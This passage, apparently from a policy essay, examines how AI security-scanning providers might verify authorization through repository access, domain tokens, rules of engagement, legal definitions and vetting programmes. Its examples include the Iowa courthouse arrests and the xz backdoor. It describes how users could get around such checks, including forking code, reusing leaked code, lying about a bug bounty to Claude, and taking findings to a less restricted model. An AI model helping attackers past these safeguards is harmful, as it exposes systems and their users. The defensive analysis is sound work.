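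If the provider discovers the mistake later, it can still tell the real owner exactly what its agent found. The clinic could then fix the flaw before the attacker used it. DigiNotar's victims lost a similar chance to protect themselves because the company delayed reporting. The provider can give this warning only if it has kept the results, and it won't have them if it has promised the customer to retain no data.

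## Checking control of a code repository

An AI provider can confirm who controls a repository about as well as it can confirm who controls a domain, but it learns less about the risk of helping. A domain name leads visitors to one website, whereas anyone with access to a repository can copy its files, so the same code may be running on thousands of other people's computers.

Suppose the contractor who built the clinic's website keeps the booking software in a private repository on GitHub and asks an AI system to search it for vulnerabilities.

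### Access to code and ownership of it

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets out what members of an organisation can do with its repositories. People with read access can view and copy the code. People with write access can also change it and accept changes that others propose. Administrators decide who gets access and can make a private repository public or delete it.

Copyright, the legal right to decide who may copy and adapt the code, is separate from all of these. The contractor might administer the repository while the clinic owns the code. In an open-source project, whose licence lets anyone study, change and share the code, hundreds of past contributors may hold copyright in small parts of it, and the current administrator may have written none of the code.

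GitHub's own vulnerability scanner offers a precedent for how much access to require. People with write access can list all its alerts, while people with read access see only the alerts on proposed changes. GitHub is stricter about passwords left in the code, and shows the full list only to administrators. An AI provider could reasonably ask for write access before reporting vulnerabilities, since a user with write access can fix them.

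### Sign-ins, installed applications and committed tokens

A provider can ask the user to sign in through GitHub and let the provider's application act on their behalf. GitHub says that a request the application makes for the user succeeds only if both the application and the user have the necessary permission, so the provider can learn what that user is allowed to do.

Sonatype runs Maven Central, a public store of Java libraries, and relies on sign-ins to decide who may publish under a name. According to its *Register a Namespace*, people who sign up with GitHub can usually publish under their GitHub username straight away. Users of other hosting services can create a temporary public repository whose name is a key that Sonatype gives them. Both methods show control of an account, but not of anyone else's project.

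An installed application is better evidence of consent. GitHub lets an organisation's owners install one and choose which repositories it can access. Repository administrators can also install one on the repositories they administer if it requests no organisation-wide permissions and no right to administer the repository, unless the owners forbid this. Other members can only ask an owner to install it. So if the provider's application is installed on the clinic's repository, someone with authority over that repository agreed to give the provider access.

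Every GitHub application can read all public repositories, so a provider that only tested whether its application could open a repository would accept any public project on the site. The provider has to confirm that the installer selected that repository. It also has to check the role of the person who requests the scan, because an installed application can use its own permissions regardless of who makes the request. Without this check, an intern who can only read the code could order a full report on its weaknesses.

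The closest equivalent to a DNS record is a committed token, a file that the user adds to the repository's default branch (the main version of the code). Drips, a service that distributes donations to open-source projects, uses this method. Drips' *Claim your open-source project* describes a file containing the address of a digital wallet. Once Drips finds the file on the default branch, whoever holds that wallet controls the project's funds on Drips.

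In 2024, a similar check by tea.xyz, a cryptocurrency project meant to reward open-source developers, led to spam. tea.xyz required a file in the repository but generated it without checking that the user had any role in the project. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository through a pull request, so strangers sent these files to projects they had nothing to do with, hoping that a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) would accept them. Gooding (2024), in *New tea.xyz Crypto Spam Targets Open Source Projects on GitHub*, counted 565 such requests. One sender said they had a job that required uploading the file and didn't know what it was for. Tumbleson (2024), a developer whose projects received more than 100 in two days, suspected that people sent requests to Ghost, a publishing program, because a tea video had used it as its example.

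Tea's chief executive, Max Howell, promised to make users prove that they could commit changes before generating the file. An AI provider should do the same, and the file should state plainly that it permits security testing. Once the provider has confirmed write access, the token adds little proof of control, but it leaves a notice that the user's colleagues can see.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
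|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The user's current access to the repository | Whether the organisation wants a scan |
| Installed application | An owner or administrator let the provider in | Whether the person requesting the scan has any role there |
| Committed token | Someone with write access accepted the file | Whether they understood it |
| A key that can read the code | The user can obtain a copy | Whether the user may change the code, or should have it at all |

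Old access to a repository causes the same problem as an unchanged DNS password. GitHub warns that a deploy key, a credential attached to a single repository, keeps working for anyone who has a copy, even after they leave the organisation.

### Forks, leaked code and libraries

Anyone can fork a public repository, which means making a linked copy in their own account. According to GitHub's *Forks*, a public fork has its own settings, and its owner decides who has access. Someone who forks a bank's open-source login library could therefore pass every check in the table without any connection to the bank.

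The provider could follow GitHub's link from a fork to the original repository and ask the user to prove control of the original. But if the user downloads the code and uploads it as a new repository, there is no link. And if the owner of a public original deletes it, an active fork becomes the new original. A provider that looks for a committed token must check the default branch itself, because forks share stored data with the original, and a stranger's change in a fork may be reachable through the original's address.

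In the earlier invented example, 760 honest users passed the check. If all 50 malicious users could also pass by copying the code they wanted to attack, they would make up 6% of those who passed, slightly more than their original 5%, so the provider would do better with no check.

Leaked private code is worse, because secrecy is part of its protection. When an organisation removes someone's access to a private repository, GitHub deletes that person's forks but can't delete copies on their computer, and it makes the organisation responsible for getting those deleted. If a company makes a public repository private, existing public forks stay public. A former employee who uploaded an old copy to a new account would have full control of that repository, and the provider might describe flaws in software that the company still runs. Asking users to verify the company's domain as well would stop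 many such people, but also honest freelancers.

Most companies' repositories also contain libraries, ready-made components that other people wrote. The contractor controls the booking software, but a flaw in one of its libraries affects everyone else who uses that library. Excluding libraries from the scan would leave the clinic's patient records exposed to such flaws. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the guide to its scanning product, therefore lets companies scan open-source code that is part of their own codebase. The exception also covers a company that added a library only to have it examined.

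### Control gained by deceit

In the case of xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, the attacker controlled the original project. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful corrections in October 2021. Other people, probably fictitious, complained by email that the founder, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. By the end of 2022, Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, was letting Jia Tan change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in.

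For more than a year before adding the backdoor, Jia Tan could have committed a token. The check would have correctly shown that Jia Tan controlled the repository, because Collin had granted that control. But Collin had been deceived about the person he was trusting, and no check of access rights can detect that.

Collin, who goes by Larhzu on GitHub, reports that Jia Tan had access only to what the project hosted on GitHub, including one subdomain, and never to the main website or Collin's own code server. A provider that also required control of the project's main domain would therefore have turned away Jia Tan, along with most honest co-maintainers.

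Someone who can plant a backdoor has less need to find accidental flaws, but can still use reports of them. In March 2023, two days after publishing a first release of xz, the attacker, Jia Tan, changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, to receive its reports of xz bugs. An AI provider that reported only to verified maintainers would also have sent its reports to Jia Tan. A scan of the repository would have missed the script that activated the backdoor, which was only in the packages that people downloaded.

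The xz takeover may not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes how the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, intercepted a similar attempt.

### Why control of one copy doesn't contain a finding

These cases lead to the main objection to checking repositories:

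1. Anyone who can read code can copy it exactly.
2. If the code has a flaw, every copy that includes the faulty lines has it too.
3. The check shows that the user controls one copy.
4. What the user learns about that copy therefore also applies to copies that belong to other people.

If this is right, the check fails to do what made the proposal attractive, which was to limit help to the user's own systems.

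A system that contains a flawed copy of the code may not be vulnerable, because whether an attacker can exploit the flaw depends on the version, the settings and the surrounding software. The xz backdoor threatened versions of Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora that connected xz to their remote login program, but not Arch Linux, Gentoo or NixOS, which didn't. Even so, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of the company's security tools, notes that a vulnerability in a popular networking library can affect thousands of other systems.

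The objection is therefore strong for libraries and weak for code that runs in one place. If the contractor wrote the appointment calendar for this clinic alone, a flaw in it is of little use for attacking anyone else. Most repositories contain both kinds of code. A scanner reports which file contains each flaw, so a provider could give the contractor full details of flaws in the calendar and apply stricter rules to flaws in the libraries.

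### Letting anyone examine open code

Defenders of open access can accept the objection and conclude that public code doesn't need the check. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), open-source projects "typically invite anyone to probe their code". Outsiders find flaws that maintainers miss, and sometimes flaws that a maintainer planted. Jia Tan, an xz maintainer, planted a backdoor that was discovered by Andres Freund, who did not maintain the project. A rule that limited AI help to people who controlled the project would have denied it to Freund while allowing it for Jia Tan.

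This is a good reason to let people search public code without proving control of it. It doesn't apply to leaked code, and an invitation to look for flaws doesn't extend to attacking the software's users. Open access also burdens maintainers, who told Axios that AI-written reports without specific details were flooding their inboxes. Requiring control of the repository would reduce the number of these reports, but so would requiring users to confirm a flaw before reporting it, and that rule wouldn't exclude people like Freund.

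### Whether patches travel as well as exploits

Another reply is that a fix can spread as far as an exploit. If the contractor finds a flaw in a library and its maintainers accept a patch, everyone who installs the new version benefits. OpenAI reports that Patch the Planet, its programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects, produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches in its first five days.

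But the finder of a flaw must send a patch to the original project, a maintainer must review it, and each user must install it. An attacker with a working exploit needs none of these people. OpenAI itself says the bottleneck is now patching rather than finding flaws. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Companies are also slow to fix flaws, even those already under attack, as the Verizon figures showed.

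Publishing a patch also shows attackers which lines were faulty. On ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Those scores date from June 2026, and newer models probably do better. The patch is still worth publishing, because without it the flaw stays open for anyone else who finds it. This justifies helping people who will report what they find, but a repository check can't identify them.

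### Finding and fixing without building an exploit

The most practical reply is to limit what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, which a malicious user can try to steer. Claude Security therefore runs scans on a powerful Mythos model but gives the customer only findings and suggested patches, so the customer can't ask that model for an exploit.

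The separation isn't complete. Each Claude Security finding includes a section on how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a similar product that tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. This lets the provider confirm the flaw without giving the customer a working exploit, but the customer can see the output of the reproduction, according to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*. Where feasible, the tool also adds a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. The test has to trigger the faulty behaviour, so it gives an attacker a starting point.

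A user could take all this to a less restricted model and ask for a working exploit. The ExploitGym scores suggest that this step is still difficult, because even a model that OpenAI had adapted for security work failed more often than it succeeded when it was given the vulnerability. Withholding the exploit therefore makes attacks harder, although this effect will shrink as models improve. It also deprives honest users of the most convincing evidence that a flaw matters. For shared code, withholding the exploit still gives more protection than the repository check, since it limits what a malicious user gets even after passing the check.

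### What AI companies require today

Both companies combine some technical evidence of access with a promise from the user.

For repositories on GitHub, Anthropic requires an owner to install its application and choose which repositories it may read. For GitLab and other hosts, the customer enters the repository's address and a key that can read it. Read access is therefore enough, and Anthropic otherwise relies on its terms, which allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan. When the owner of a Claude Security project leaves the company, the project's new owner can see its findings, even for repositories they can't open on GitHub.

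Anthropic's terms for an earlier research preview allowed a company to scan code it owns and any open-source project that it maintains or "actively contributes to". The current terms allow it to scan open-source code only if that code is in the company's own codebase. A company that contributes to a library without using it may therefore no longer scan the library with this product, even though its engineers may be well placed to fix what they find.

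OpenAI's cloud product scans GitHub repositories that the customer has connected. Its plugin can also scan a copy on the user's own computer, where there may be no administrator to ask. In *Codex Security plugin*, OpenAI tells users to scan only what they own or what their organisation authorizes them to assess, and warns them not to treat a finding as an instruction to test unrelated targets. For a local copy, this rule is a form of stated permission. The wording is more permissive than Anthropic's, since a company could authorize an employee to assess a library that neither of them owns.

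Open-source maintainers who work alone can apply for looser safeguards under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. They need photo identification and a description of their work, but Anthropic doesn't list control of a repository among the requirements. It aims to decide within two days. Individuals can get help with confirming vulnerabilities, but only organisations can apply for help with exploit development. OpenAI likewise puts exploit development under a separate form of access, Daybreak Red, which requires additional verification.

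Both companies also pay for work on open-source projects. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. More than 30 projects, including Python and the download tool cURL, have joined Patch the Planet, which gives them credits and conditional access to Codex Security.

### Reporting a flaw in someone else's code

Coordinated disclosure is the usual practice for people who find a flaw in code they don't own. The finder privately tells those who can fix it, gives them time to prepare a patch, and only then publishes the details so that users know to update. The finder doesn't need to control the project. Anthropic accepts this kind of independent work in its verification programme, although Claude Security's terms would rule out scanning the project with that product.

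Someone who finds a flaw should confirm it before reporting it. With open-source software, they can do this on a copy running on their own computer, without touching anyone else's system. An outsider can't test a website this way, which is another reason to treat code and live sites differently.

If the contractor's scan finds a flaw in a library, the contractor needs to tell the library's maintainers as well as fix the clinic's copy. A provider could make this a condition of receiving details about third-party code. But if 500 customers scanned the same library, its maintainers might receive 500 reports of one flaw. In Patch the Planet, security researchers check findings and remove duplicates before contacting maintainers, and they follow each project's disclosure process. A provider could do the same for flaws that turn up in several customers' repositories, as long as it didn't reveal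 which customers use the software.

Freund's handling of xz shows when to depart from the usual route. On 28 March 2024, he privately alerted Debian and a mailing list for Linux distributors, and Debian reverted to an older version of xz the same day. He published a warning on 29 March, without waiting for the project to release a fix. Writing to xz's contact address would have alerted the attacker, because the address forwarded mail to Jia Tan until 30 March.

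## What counts as permission to test a system

Anyone may look for flaws in open-source software on their own computer, because the licence already allows it. But testing a live system requires authorization from someone entitled to give it, because other people run the system and depend on it. A target check treats control of the system as a sign of that entitlement, but people who share a system can disagree about who may authorize an outsider to attack it. In 2019, for example, an Iowa sheriff jailed two security testers despite their signed letter of permission.

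### What a complete authorization contains

Testers and their clients usually set out the permission in a document called the rules of engagement. SANS's *SEC536*, a worksheet for preparing one, has the stated goal of keeping professional testers out of prison.

NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115, by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), includes a template for rules of engagement. The template covers the systems to test, the people involved, the schedule, the permitted techniques and the handling of any data the testers find. The parties also agree in advance when testers must stop, and the people accountable sign the document.

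The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by a group of practitioners, puts more weight on ownership. Testers who follow it confirm that the client owns the addresses on its list before they attack any, since one wrong entry could lead them to break into a stranger's computer. They also find out which of the client's servers other companies run.

Ready-made forms follow the same pattern. Ezel's *Penetration Testing Authorization* (2026) has a line for verifying the client's ownership or control of each target, and another for written permission from every outside owner, host, tenant or customer. The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires an approved plan that lists the systems, methods, and start and end dates. Hexnode's *What are the rules of engagement in penetration testing?* recommends an emergency stop procedure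 in case a test disrupts a live system.

The table applies these parts to the clinic whose website an outside firm wants to test with an AI system.

| Part | What the clinic and the firm might agree | What a token on clinic.example would show |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor with authority | The clinic's director signs, and the hosting platform consents to any test of its servers | Somebody who can edit the domain's records or the site cooperated |
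| Named systems | The booking site, but not the payments page | The domain name, with no exceptions |
| Methods | Confirm flaws with made-up patients, and never flood the site with traffic | Nothing |
| Dates | Two weeks in June, at night | That somebody had access when they placed it |
| Contacts | A phone number at the clinic and one at the firm | Nothing |
| Stop procedure | Either side can halt the test with a phone call | Nothing, unless the provider keeps checking that the token is still there |

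The clinic can settle most of these by deciding what it wants, but it can't settle the first one alone, because the director's signature gives permission only for the listed systems the director has authority over.

### Testing a rented system

Large cloud companies publish rules on how customers may test the systems they rent. For some years, AWS has let customers test their own installations of listed services without asking first. They may not test the infrastructure that AWS itself runs, and they may try to knock a system offline with floods of traffic only under separate rules. Testing a clinic's rented AWS servers therefore requires permission from both the clinic and Amazon, and Amazon has already given its permission for the tests its policy allows.

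The smaller platform that hosts clinic.example may have no published rules, or its contract may forbid testing, so the clinic has to ask the platform for permission. The clinic has even less say over software it only subscribes to, such as an online payroll service, because it controls only its own account.

An AI provider could look up which company runs the server behind a domain and apply that company's published rules. This would work for the big cloud companies. For other hosts, the provider would have to ask the user for the host's consent and then judge whether it was genuine.

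### Authorization in American law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The Act defines exceeding authorized access but not "without authorization", and it does not list who can give permission.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. His job gave him access to the database, but only for police work. The justices held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. They read the law as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

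Under the ruling, authorization doesn't depend on purpose, so an employee with access to the clinic's records doesn't break this particular law by reading them for a bad reason. The ruling gives outside testers much less protection, since they begin with no access. The justices also left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can, so it is uncertain whether a tester who goes outside the agreed scope has committed a crime or only broken a contract.

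In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that combined people's accounts from several social networks, and Facebook users had agreed to let it into theirs. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop, but Power continued. A federal appeals court held that Power lacked authorization after receiving the letter, even though the users had consented. The court reasoned that a bank customer can lend a friend the key to a safe deposit box, but the bank can still turn the friend away for arriving with a shotgun. Similarly, the clinic's consent might not protect the testing firm once the platform had told it to stop.

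In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test solely to find or fix flaws, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems and their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. But the policy doesn't make unauthorized access authorized. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and a company can still sue.

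AI companies may soon have legal reasons of their own to be careful. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills on advanced AI and finds that none has a safe harbour (protection from legal action) for security research done with AI. The bills regulate developers instead of researchers. One, from Michigan, would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Legislators presumably had attacks on power grids in mind, but a cautious developer might also refuse to help a researcher whose permission it couldn't confirm.

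### Britain and Germany in 2026

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* comes closer to identifying who can give permission. A person's access is unauthorized if they are not entitled to control access of that kind and have no consent from anyone who is. This definition would work for the clinic's testing firm if someone could establish whether the clinic, the contractor or the platform was entitled to control access to each part of the site.

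The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for researchers who act in good faith without consent. In February 2026, the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed requiring the government to review whether such a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May, the government announced that it would update the Act as part of a National Security Bill. It promised in its briefing notes to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" (quoted in CyberUp Campaign, *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*).

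The government had not yet published a draft, and The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reports that it was unclear whether ministers would include a defence. Some experts fear that any protection would cover very few researchers, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*. The reform is also likely to be slow. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a senior officer who expects another part of the package, new powers to restrict suspected hackers, in late 2027 or early 2028.

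In Germany, it is a crime to bypass security measures to access data without authorization. The Justice Ministry drafted an exemption for security researchers in late 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. In August 2026, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) were still calling for changes to the law in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper written on behalf of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer scientists' society. In its announcement, *Zeit zu handeln*, the society also asks for better treatment of volunteers who look for security flaws.

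A tester can easily go beyond what a client can permit, as a German case shows. A business that used software from the company Modern Solution hired a freelance programmer to investigate a fault. The programmer found a password stored in the software and used it to open a database on Modern Solution's server, which held data on about 700,000 shoppers. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined him €3,000, and a higher court later upheld his conviction. The client could have its own copy of the software examined, but it could not authorize access to the vendor's database.

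### The arrests at the Dallas County Courthouse

Coalfire, a Colorado security company, tested Iowa's court system in 2015, and court officials hired it again in 2019. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by the testers' lawyer, gives their side. The rules of engagement set the dates, 8 to 13 September, and named the buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. Testers could pick locks but not cause significant damage. The officials didn't want local police to know in advance, so they signed a letter for the two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, to show to anyone who stopped them.

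The letter was enough at first. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that a state trooper who came across the testers in another building verified their authorization and let them carry on. On the night of 10 September, the testers reached the courthouse in Adel and found a door unlocked. They locked it, got in without a key, set off the alarm and waited for the police.

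Six officers arrived. According to the *Statement of Facts*, a sergeant called one of the officials who had signed the letter, and the official confirmed that the testers were supposed to be there. A deputy told them they could go, but they stayed to answer questions about their work.

About two minutes later, the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and decided in less than a minute to jail them. They spent about 20 hours there, accused of burglary and possessing burglars' tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known.

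### Who could have said yes

Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported that Leonard insisted only he could authorize such a test. Iowa Capital Dispatch (2023) reported that when the testers sued, the county argued that the state court administrator had no power to let anyone into a county-owned building.

The county had a serious argument, because Iowa's counties own and protect the courthouses and provide space in them for the state's courts (Associated Press, 2019). The building in Adel also holds county offices unconnected with the courts. But the *Statement of Facts* quotes testimony in which Leonard accepted that court and county staff met to plan the building's security, and the county attorney said that a judge chaired the committee. The courts therefore had some say over the building's security, although they paid no rent.

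The courts hired an outside law firm to investigate, and the Associated Press (2019) reported its conclusions. The courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but it was unclear whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The investigators found no deception by the court officials or Coalfire. They thought the greatest problem was that neither group had considered the effect on the counties.

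The two sides also disagreed about what the contract allowed. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that court officials and Coalfire's staff gave investigators different accounts of when the break-ins were supposed to happen. One clause limited testing to between 6am and 6pm Mountain time, although Iowa is in the Central zone. Another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), court officials told state senators that they had not expected night visits or testing outside the areas they controlled. They had expected lockpicking, but only to enter their own data storage rooms.

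The same summary helps explain the confusion. Coalfire was told in 2015 that the courts did not control the courthouses, but possibly was not told again in 2019. Coalfire drafted the new contract from the old one, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it.

The charges were reduced from burglary to trespass on 29 October 2019. McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, refused to call this a win for his employees. The county dropped the case after talks between Coalfire, the county attorney and the sheriff's office, SC Magazine reported in *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. On 21 January 2026, the testers agreed to dismiss their lawsuit in return for $600,000 from the defendants. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts.

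The settlement left open whether the court officials could have authorized the test. The sergeant had confirmed by phone that the letter was genuine, but not that the people who signed it had authority over the building. An AI provider that asked users to upload a contract would be in the same position. It could call the clinic's director and confirm that the signature was real, but still not know whether the director could authorize a test of the platform.

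A target check would have done no better, because court employees worked in the building every day and could have put up any notice the testers asked for. That is roughly equivalent to placing a token on a website.

The case concerned a building, and the charges were burglary and trespass, not computer crime. A dispute over a website could be worse in one respect, because a hosting company might discover an AI agent's test only after the agent had finished and the user had the results. At the courthouse, the alarm brought police and deputies while the testers were still inside.

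Iowa's chief justice responded by banning after-hours entry by testers and ordering officials to have a lawyer review every contract and to consult sheriffs and other local officials before a test. These rules reduce the risk that an armed officer mistakes a tester for a burglar, which worried several officials who spoke to the senators. But a test that everybody expects reveals less about how staff would respond to a real intruder. De Mercurio and Wynn complain that Iowa has since restricted the kind of testing that found the weaknesses.

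### Permission for anyone who follows the rules

Some organisations give anyone permission to test some of their systems. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report flaws and usually which systems they may test. A bug bounty also offers payment for reports. Both are standing authorizations, so a researcher can start without signing a contract or asking first.

Since 2020, Binding Operational Directive 20-01 has required US federal civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. Each agency must name the systems in scope, state which kinds of testing it allows, and promise not to take legal action against people who try in good faith to follow the policy. The government's model policy excludes vendors' systems, because an agency can't promise that a vendor won't sue.

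People who hunt for bugs under these policies are legitimate testers, but they don't control the systems they test and have no client who does, so they can't place a token. For these users, an AI provider could check the organisation's published scope instead of running the target check. This would also expose some false claims. An attacker told Claude that an assault on Mexico's tax authority was part of a bug bounty, which a provider could have tried to verify. Some programmes, however, are open only to invited researchers and publish nothing that a provider could check.

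A published scope doesn't separate honest users from malicious ones, because anybody can point to it. It shows that the owner has agreed to let strangers look for flaws, but not to let them keep the findings to themselves or sell them. An AI provider could reduce that risk by sending serious findings to the organisation and the user at the same time. An honest user would report them to the organisation anyway.

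The provider would also have to read the conditions. Many programmes forbid automated scanning or tell researchers to stop as soon as they reach personal data, and an AI agent that ignored these limits would exceed the permission even on a system in scope.

### Services that only told users to behave

Stresser sites, also called booters, show the risk of relying on users' promises. For a few dollars, customers could direct a flood of traffic at any internet address and knock it offline. Many operators presented their sites as tools for customers to test whether their own networks could withstand such a flood, and their terms forbade attacks on anyone else.

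In December 2022, US authorities seized 48 of these sites' domains and charged six people. FBI agents had tested the services by opening accounts and using them to attack computers the FBI controlled. In an affidavit supporting the seizures, an agent swore that none of the tested sites had asked the FBI to show that it owned or had any right to the computers it was attacking. The agent added that a service with a legitimate purpose would be expected to ask.

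Terms of use had not protected an earlier operator either. Matthew Gatrel ran DownThem, whose records listed more than 2,000 users and 200,000 attacks, some on schools and local governments. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

Legitimate companies in the same line of business do check. Loader.io, which tests how many visitors a website can handle by sending it artificial traffic, has long required customers to place a verification token on the site first. Requiring a token might not have saved the stresser operators, though, because their attacks also bounced traffic off other people's servers to make it stronger, and the owners of those servers hadn't consented. Even a customer testing their own network had no authority to permit the use of those servers.

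An AI provider whose model refuses openly criminal requests, and which bans the attackers it finds, is in a very different position from a stresser. But a ticked box labelled "I am authorized to test this system" is the same evidence that the stressers collected. If the provider's own agent will carry out the attack, the affidavit suggests that investigators would ask why the provider accepted that evidence.

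### A token for a named tester

Under the simplest form of the proposal, the clinic's testing firm fails the check even though it has permission to test. The clinic could fix this by placing a token that names the firm.

The firm would tell the AI provider which site it wanted to test. The provider would generate a record tied to the firm's account, and the clinic would add it to the domain's records. Anyone reading the record could see that it permitted a test, which they couldn't tell from an ordinary string of random characters. The clinic could withdraw its permission by deleting the record, as long as the provider checked for it before each session.

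There is no common standard for a record in which an owner authorizes a named company to attack a site, but most of the parts of such a record already exist. A testing firm that uses AWS's product can ask its client to publish the token that AWS generated for the firm's account. The IETF's draft on domain checks describes how a domain's owner can delegate a check to somebody else. Let's Encrypt's standing record for certificates names one account and can include an end date. However, these records concern control of a domain or the right to obtain a certificate, not permission to attack a site.

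Such a record would be better evidence than the contractor's ordinary token, because whoever published it would know what they were agreeing to. But the contractor might still publish it without the clinic's knowledge. A provider could ask for a second confirmation from somebody at the clinic who doesn't manage the website, though this would add more delay.

The record wouldn't resolve a dispute like the one in Iowa either, because the court officials wanted the test and would have published a record for Coalfire as readily as they signed the letter. If a platform or a payments company also has a claim to the system, the provider needs that company's permission, through a second record or published rules like AWS's.

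### A scope that software can read

A record could also contain the terms of the test in a form that software can follow. For the clinic, it might look like this invented example:

```
tester:   account 4821
systems:  clinic.example, www.clinic.example
exclude:  pay.clinic.example
methods:  scan; confirm flaws with test data only
dates:    8 to 19 June, 22:00 to 05:00
stop:     delete this record or call the duty manager
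```

This would supply most of the details that a token alone lacks. An AI system could refuse to start on 7 June, and could decline a request to test the payments page without interpreting a contract.

The nearest thing in wide use is security.txt, a small file on a website that tells researchers how to report flaws. RFC 9116, an internet standard from 2022, defines its format. The file must include a contact and an expiry date and can link to the organisation's disclosure policy, but it has no standard field for scope or permitted methods. RFC 9116 also warns researchers not to treat the file's presence as permission to test, or its absence as a refusal.

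HackerOne, one of the largest bug bounty platforms, stores each programme's scope as structured data. Each domain or app has an entry showing whether researchers may submit flaws in it, and testers can load these lists into their tools. Conditions about testing methods are still mostly written in ordinary prose. The format also belongs to the platform, so an organisation that runs its own programme has no equivalent that every AI provider would recognise.

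A standard format for domains and dates would be easy to write, but one for methods would be harder. For example, "confirm flaws with test data only" doesn't specify whether an agent may log in with a password it has guessed. An AI model could interpret the phrase in context, but the clinic might have meant something else, as the court officials did when they approved lockpicking.

A list also establishes permission only if the person who wrote it had the authority to grant it. The clinic's contractor could add another company's server to the file by mistake, and software would follow the entry exactly. The provider should therefore treat the file as a limit on what it will test and require separate evidence for each system listed. With both the tester's record and the scope file, the provider would have better evidence than it now gets from most testing firms' clients, but it would still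 depend on the clinic knowing which systems it may offer for testing.

Neither remedy works for a covert test. If the clinic wants to find out whether its own IT staff would notice a break-in, it can't ask those staff to publish a record announcing one. Iowa's court officials did not tell the police for a similar reason. The firm would have to show the AI provider privately that it has permission, for instance with its contract and a call to the client. The provider would again have to decide how far to trust the firm.

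## Checking who the user is instead of what they own

An AI provider could vet a testing firm once, instead of looking for a token or a contract before every test. The firm would prove who it is and what work it does, and the provider would loosen its safeguards for that work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run programmes like this for security professionals. Under such a programme, the clinic's testing firm wouldn't need the contractor to place a token, but the provider wouldn't learn from this vetting whether the firm had the right to test clinic.example.

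### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul takes his examples from biology. One is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. His system would handle such questions in four steps.

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
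2. The provider decides what proof each category requires. Basic biology might need none, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model answers, software checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has supplied the proof. If not, it can refuse and explain which proof is missing. When the software is unsure about the category, the system might draft the answer but log it and review it before release.

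This would also make it harder to split an attack into innocent-looking questions, because the system would refuse the sensitive ones by default, however the user worded them.

Wybitul argues that access controls can only improve on over-refusal. If the provider asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, users who have proof get an answer and nobody loses access. He adds that this need not reduce safety, as long as the requirements deter the overwhelming majority of attackers.

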